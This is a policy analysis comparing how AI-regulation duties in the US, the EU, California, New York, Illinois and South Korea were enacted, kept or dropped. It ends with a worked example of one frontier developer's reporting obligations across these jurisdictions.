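The federal reporting duty and the export licence requirement for model weights came from the same administration and the same agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and used the same 10^26 threshold. Both then came under the same new president. They differed in legal form, and the reporting duty was lighter because it required only information, not permission. If lighter duties lasted longer, the reporting duty should have outlasted the licence requirement. Instead, Trump revoked the reporting duty in a day, while the licence requirement was still in the Code of Federal Regulations more than a year after Commerce stopped enforcing it.

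Legal form explains that difference, but the difference mattered little in practice because companies could ignore both duties after May 2025. If BIS had finished its reporting rule before the inauguration, the rule would probably have stayed valid but gone unenforced, like the export rule.

The EU's duties to notify the Commission and to reduce systemic risks are a closer match. They are in the same act, cover nearly the same companies, started on the same day and went through the same negotiations in 2026. The main difference is that reducing risks is a heavier duty than notifying. Lawmakers left both unchanged, so a duty doesn't have to be light to last. The heavier duty relies on the notices, so the two aren't fully independent, but lawmakers could still have dropped it and kept the notices.

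The same negotiations did delay the duties on high-risk systems. Those duties are in the same statute as the duties on large models, were handled by the same lawmakers, and are also fairly heavy. But they cover far more companies, they hadn't started yet, and the standards for complying with them weren't ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that both member states and companies had raised serious concerns about the timetable. Lawmakers also extended some of the Act's relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

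Another EU duty makes it possible to separate how heavy a duty is from how many companies it covers. The requirement to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot was due to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as many of the high-risk duties. The chatbot duty also covers a great many companies, but it is light, and according to Cooley it was not postponed.

| | Few companies | Many companies |
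|---|---|---|
| Light duty | Notifying the Commission of large models: unchanged | Telling people about chatbots: started on time |
| Heavy duty | Reducing systemic risks: unchanged | High-risk duties: delayed by 12 to 16 months |

Of these four, lawmakers delayed only the heavy duty on many companies. The pattern isn't perfect, because they also relaxed a few light duties on many companies, such as staff training. Missing standards were also less of a problem for the chatbot duty, since a company doesn't need a standard to tell people about a chatbot.

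California's SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and compute threshold, and both went to Governor Newsom. He vetoed SB 1047, which had heavier duties, and signed SB 53. This is the best evidence that lighter duties help a bill become law, although industry support had also grown by the time of SB 53. It isn't evidence about whether lighter duties last longer, because SB 1047 never took effect.

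### What helps a duty become law

Lighter duties helped in California and New York, where governors refused heavy bills and accepted lighter ones. But they weren't enough in Utah, and the EU and Colorado both enacted heavy duties. Illinois added audits to California's model and still passed its law almost unopposed.

Industry support fits the state laws for frontier models somewhat better. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes a fierce technology lobby against the Illinois bill that did not include Anthropic and OpenAI. Industry support is hard to separate from light duties, though both companies also accepted the audits. Colorado's 2024 act passed despite business objections.

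The sponsor's party seems to matter less. LegiScan classes SB 53 as a partisan bill, with two Democratic sponsors, and the Illinois bill as broadly bipartisan. After Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) said it followed similar laws in California and New York, both run by Democrats. Utah's bill, written by a Republican in a Republican state, failed. The White House had more influence over Utah's legislators than over those in the three Democratic states, which explains the results better than the sponsors' party does.

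Covering few firms also helps a rule last, because the revenue limit in the state laws left trade groups with few affected start-ups to cite. Legal form mostly affects how quickly a rule can be made or dropped. Biden's order and the export rule were quick to create, but the next administration abandoned both.

### What keeps a duty in force

Light duties, which require little of companies, have a poor record of lasting once enacted. Trump revoked the federal reporting duty, New York's legislators removed the reporting of near misses, and Colorado's legislators dropped reports to the attorney general. The best evidence that light duties do last comes from laws that cover many businesses. Colorado kept its notices and explanations when it abandoned the duty of care, and the EU's chatbot duty started on time. Requiring little may therefore protect a duty mainly when many companies have to comply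 with it.

Partisan authorship explains the two federal endings well, but those are the only cases in which the opposing party took over. California, New York, Illinois and Colorado have each had the same governor throughout, so nobody knows how their laws would fare under a hostile one. A duty can also end without a change of party, as in Colorado, where the same governor and main sponsor replaced their own act.

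Industry support probably helps protect a law from lawsuits, which may be why SB 53 has avoided a challenge like the one xAI brought against California's lighter law on training data. Companies also have less to gain from attacking a single state's law now that three states have similar ones. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard. A developer that got New York's law repealed would still have to publish nearly the same documents for California. Opponents would gain much more from a federal law that overrides all three.

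The EU and Colorado cases suggest that the number of firms covered matters most when the duty is heavy. But the federal reporting duty ended even though it covered few firms.

Legal form is the best general explanation, if it includes who can stop a duty alone. A president could revoke Biden's order alone. An agency could stop enforcing the export rule, though it could not repeal the rule by press release. The EU's notification duty is safer, because two institutions would have to vote to end it. In the three states, only the legislature can repeal the law, but the attorney general alone can seek its main civil penalties. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's text both bar private citizens from suing under the law, so an attorney general who disliked either law could leave most of it unenforced.

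None of the five explanations covers the effect of being grouped with other measures. Both of Biden's duties were hurt by the more controversial measures packaged with them, while popular child-safety laws helped the state transparency laws when the Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025.

### Research on lasting disclosure laws

Fung and colleagues call a disclosure law sustainable only if people use the information more, it becomes more accurate, and it covers more of the problem. A duty that stays in force only as a paperwork exercise does not qualify. Their examples of laws that started weak and mostly stayed weak include those requiring disclosure of union finances and advance notice of factory closures.

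Of the social policies studied in detail, mortgage disclosure improved the most. Congress passed it in 1975 over the banks' opposition, by 47 votes to 45 in the Senate and 177 to 147 in the House. At first, banks only had to make available at their offices the number and value of their loans in each neighbourhood. By 1989 Congress had required lenders to report the race, sex and income of applicants, including those they turned down. The margin of a vote therefore doesn't determine how long a disclosure law lasts, so the Illinois law may not last even though the House passed it unanimously.

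Community groups used the mortgage figures to bargain with banks that wanted to merge, because a 1977 law required regulators to consider a bank's record of local lending when reviewing its merger application. This light reporting duty became more useful because Congress had linked it to a heavier duty. The EU's notification duty is similarly linked to the duty to reduce risks, while Biden's reporting duty had no such link.

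Public alarm can fade before a disclosure law passes. In 1999 an expert panel estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and asked for public reports of serious errors. Two weeks later, 51 per cent of poll respondents had heard of the panel's findings, and members of Congress soon introduced at least seven bills. The effort stalled within months, after doctors' and hospitals' associations opposed reports that named individual hospitals. Patients had no comparable organisation, because most people rarely go to hospital and often don't know when an error has happened. Alarm over the AI hacking incidents of 2026 may likewise fade before legislators close the gaps in the state laws.

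According to Fung and colleagues, a lasting disclosure law needs organised groups that represent users, information that people can understand and compare, and some disclosers who benefit from it. The state AI laws meet the first condition fairly well. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) names three advocacy groups as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Secure AI later worked on the Illinois bill, and the Midas Project checks what developers publish. Some developers also benefit, because the laws make their competitors publish the kind of information these developers already published voluntarily. Food manufacturers had a similar reason to support national nutrition labels, which spared them from conflicting state rules.

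The weak point is that developers' risk summaries are hard to compare. Each developer chooses its own risk tiers and tests, so a reader can't easily tell which company is more careful. An Illinois law requires large developers to provide their summaries in machine-readable form, which will make them easier to collect, but not easier to compare if developers measure different things.

These findings come from research on American disclosure policies, and that research didn't test whether light rules outlast heavy ones. A policy can also last without working. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil studied eighteen policies and found that such policies are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive, often because the information is incomplete or irrelevant to its intended users.

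### Company-ownership reporting

A recent American case shows that a statute can also fail to protect a light duty. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required a very wide range of companies to tell the Treasury who owned and controlled them. Leddy explains in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* that supporters wanted to help investigators find shell companies used for crimes such as money laundering. For most companies, the duty meant filling in a form and keeping it up to date.

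The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) stopped enforcing the duty in early 2025 and issued an interim rule on 21 March that exempted American companies (Boardman Clark, *FinCEN Issues Final Rule Exempting U.S. Companies and Persons*, 2026). The exemption became permanent on 14 August 2026 (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). Foreign companies still have to report.

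The Act lets the Treasury exempt classes of companies by regulation, and the Treasury used that power to exempt nearly everyone Congress had meant to cover, without Congress repealing anything. Putting a duty in a statute therefore protects it only as far as the statute limits the officials who administer it. The FRONTIER Act, which is pending in Congress, has a milder version of the same weakness, since it would let an official raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

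The duty's breadth probably mattered too. The headline of the U.S. Department of the Treasury's announcement, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), includes the phrase "Millions of Small Business Owners." Even a small burden on each of them could make the duty unpopular. But the same administration ended the AI reporting duty, which covered a handful of very large companies, so breadth can't be the whole explanation.

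The two reporting duties also had similar users. Ownership reports went mainly to investigators, and reports on AI training went to Commerce officials. Both groups work for the government that decided to stop collecting the reports. Journalists and campaigners had never seen either set, so they lost little when collection stopped.

Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) says the final rule may not permanently end reporting by American companies. Because the statute remains, a later administration could write a new rule without going back to Congress. It would have to collect the information again, though, since FinCEN plans to delete what Americans have already reported.

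### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is a test case outside the United States and Europe. Its AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the Act regulates AI with a high impact on people, high-performance AI, and the disclosure of AI-generated content.

South Korea's compute threshold for high-performance AI is 10^26 FLOP, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says a system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights. These extra conditions make the category narrower than the EU's, which is presumed to include any general-purpose model above a lower threshold.

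The developer of such a system must assess and reduce its risks, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act therefore combines a substantive duty with a reporting duty, as the EU's does. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* adds that a system can count as both high-performance and high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply.

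The maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), for failures such as not appointing a Korean representative, refusing an inspection or ignoring an order to correct a violation. A developer that skipped its risk assessment would apparently be fined only if it then refused a ministry order to comply.

The ministry has also delayed the fines. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that it refused companies' request to suspend the duties themselves. It offered a grace period of at least a year instead. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

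Accounts differ on how much enforcement remains. AlgeriaTech says the ministry can still investigate companies and order them to stop a dangerous service. The International Trade Administration (2026), a US government agency, reports that the ministry will generally defer investigations as well as fines, except for serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. Both can be right if the ministry has kept its powers but plans to use them rarely. Fines could begin on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, and officials have left room to extend the grace period.

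The Korean case fits the legal-form explanation best. The ministry suspended the penalties for both light and heavy duties without a new vote in parliament. The reporting duties also drew criticism, even though they were light. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticised both the compute threshold and "process-heavy reporting".

The case fits the other explanations less well. The government that delayed enforcement was promoting the Act, so partisan hostility isn't necessary for a delay. The high-performance duties cover very few companies, but they got the same grace period as everything else in the Act, which is another example of a duty being treated the same as the rest of its package.

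### One developer in four Januaries

Suppose an American company has revenue of $2 billion a year and trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It keeps the weights in the United States but offers the model to customers in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. The table shows the legal duties the company would have if it released the model in January of each year. The last two rows assume that the law doesn't change.

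| Release | US government | European Commission | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Answers to Commerce's survey, until 20 January | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| January 2026 | Nothing | Notice of the model; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Public framework and model report; summaries of internal risks; incident reports | Nothing yet | Nothing |
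| January 2027 | Nothing compulsory | Same, now with fines | Same | Much the same as California, plus an ownership statement and a share of costs | Model report, summaries, incident reports, ownership statement and fee |
| January 2028 | Nothing compulsory | Same | Same | Same | Same, plus a public framework and a yearly audit |

In January 2025 the company would have had to answer only if BIS had sent it the survey, because the regulation requiring regular reports was unfinished. The export rule came out that month but did not require licences until May, and this company was not sending its weights abroad anyway.

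By January 2026 the company's EU notice would already have been due. The model's training computation was 30 times the EU threshold, so a steady 90-day training run would cross the threshold on the third day. The notice would be due by the 17th day at the latest, and probably sooner, because the company would have known the run's size when planning it. The Commission could not yet fine a company that missed the deadline.

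In January 2027, one accident could require a company to report to five offices. Suppose the company loses control of a model on 10 January, someone is injured, and the company finds out the same day. It must tell New York's AI office and Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general by 13 January, and California's Office of Emergency Services by 25 January. The EU statute sets no fixed number of days, but the EU's AI Office expects a report without undue delay. If there were still an imminent danger to life, the company would have to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

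Lawyers disagree about when Illinois starts requiring model reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* puts the start in 2028, but the statute gives that date only for the framework and the audit, so 2027 is the better reading. The difference hardly matters to this company, which has to publish almost the same report for California and New York.

The penalties are much less uniform. If the company released the model in January 2027 without any of the required state reports, each of the three states could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, for a combined maximum of $3 million. A serious breach of the EU's rules could cost the company 3 per cent of its turnover, or $60 million.

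In January 2028 the company would need a framework that satisfied Illinois, and it would have to hire an auditor that year. It could use the framework it already had for the other two states. None of the three states would require it to announce the training run beforehand, so of the governments in the table, only the EU would be entitled to notice before training finished.
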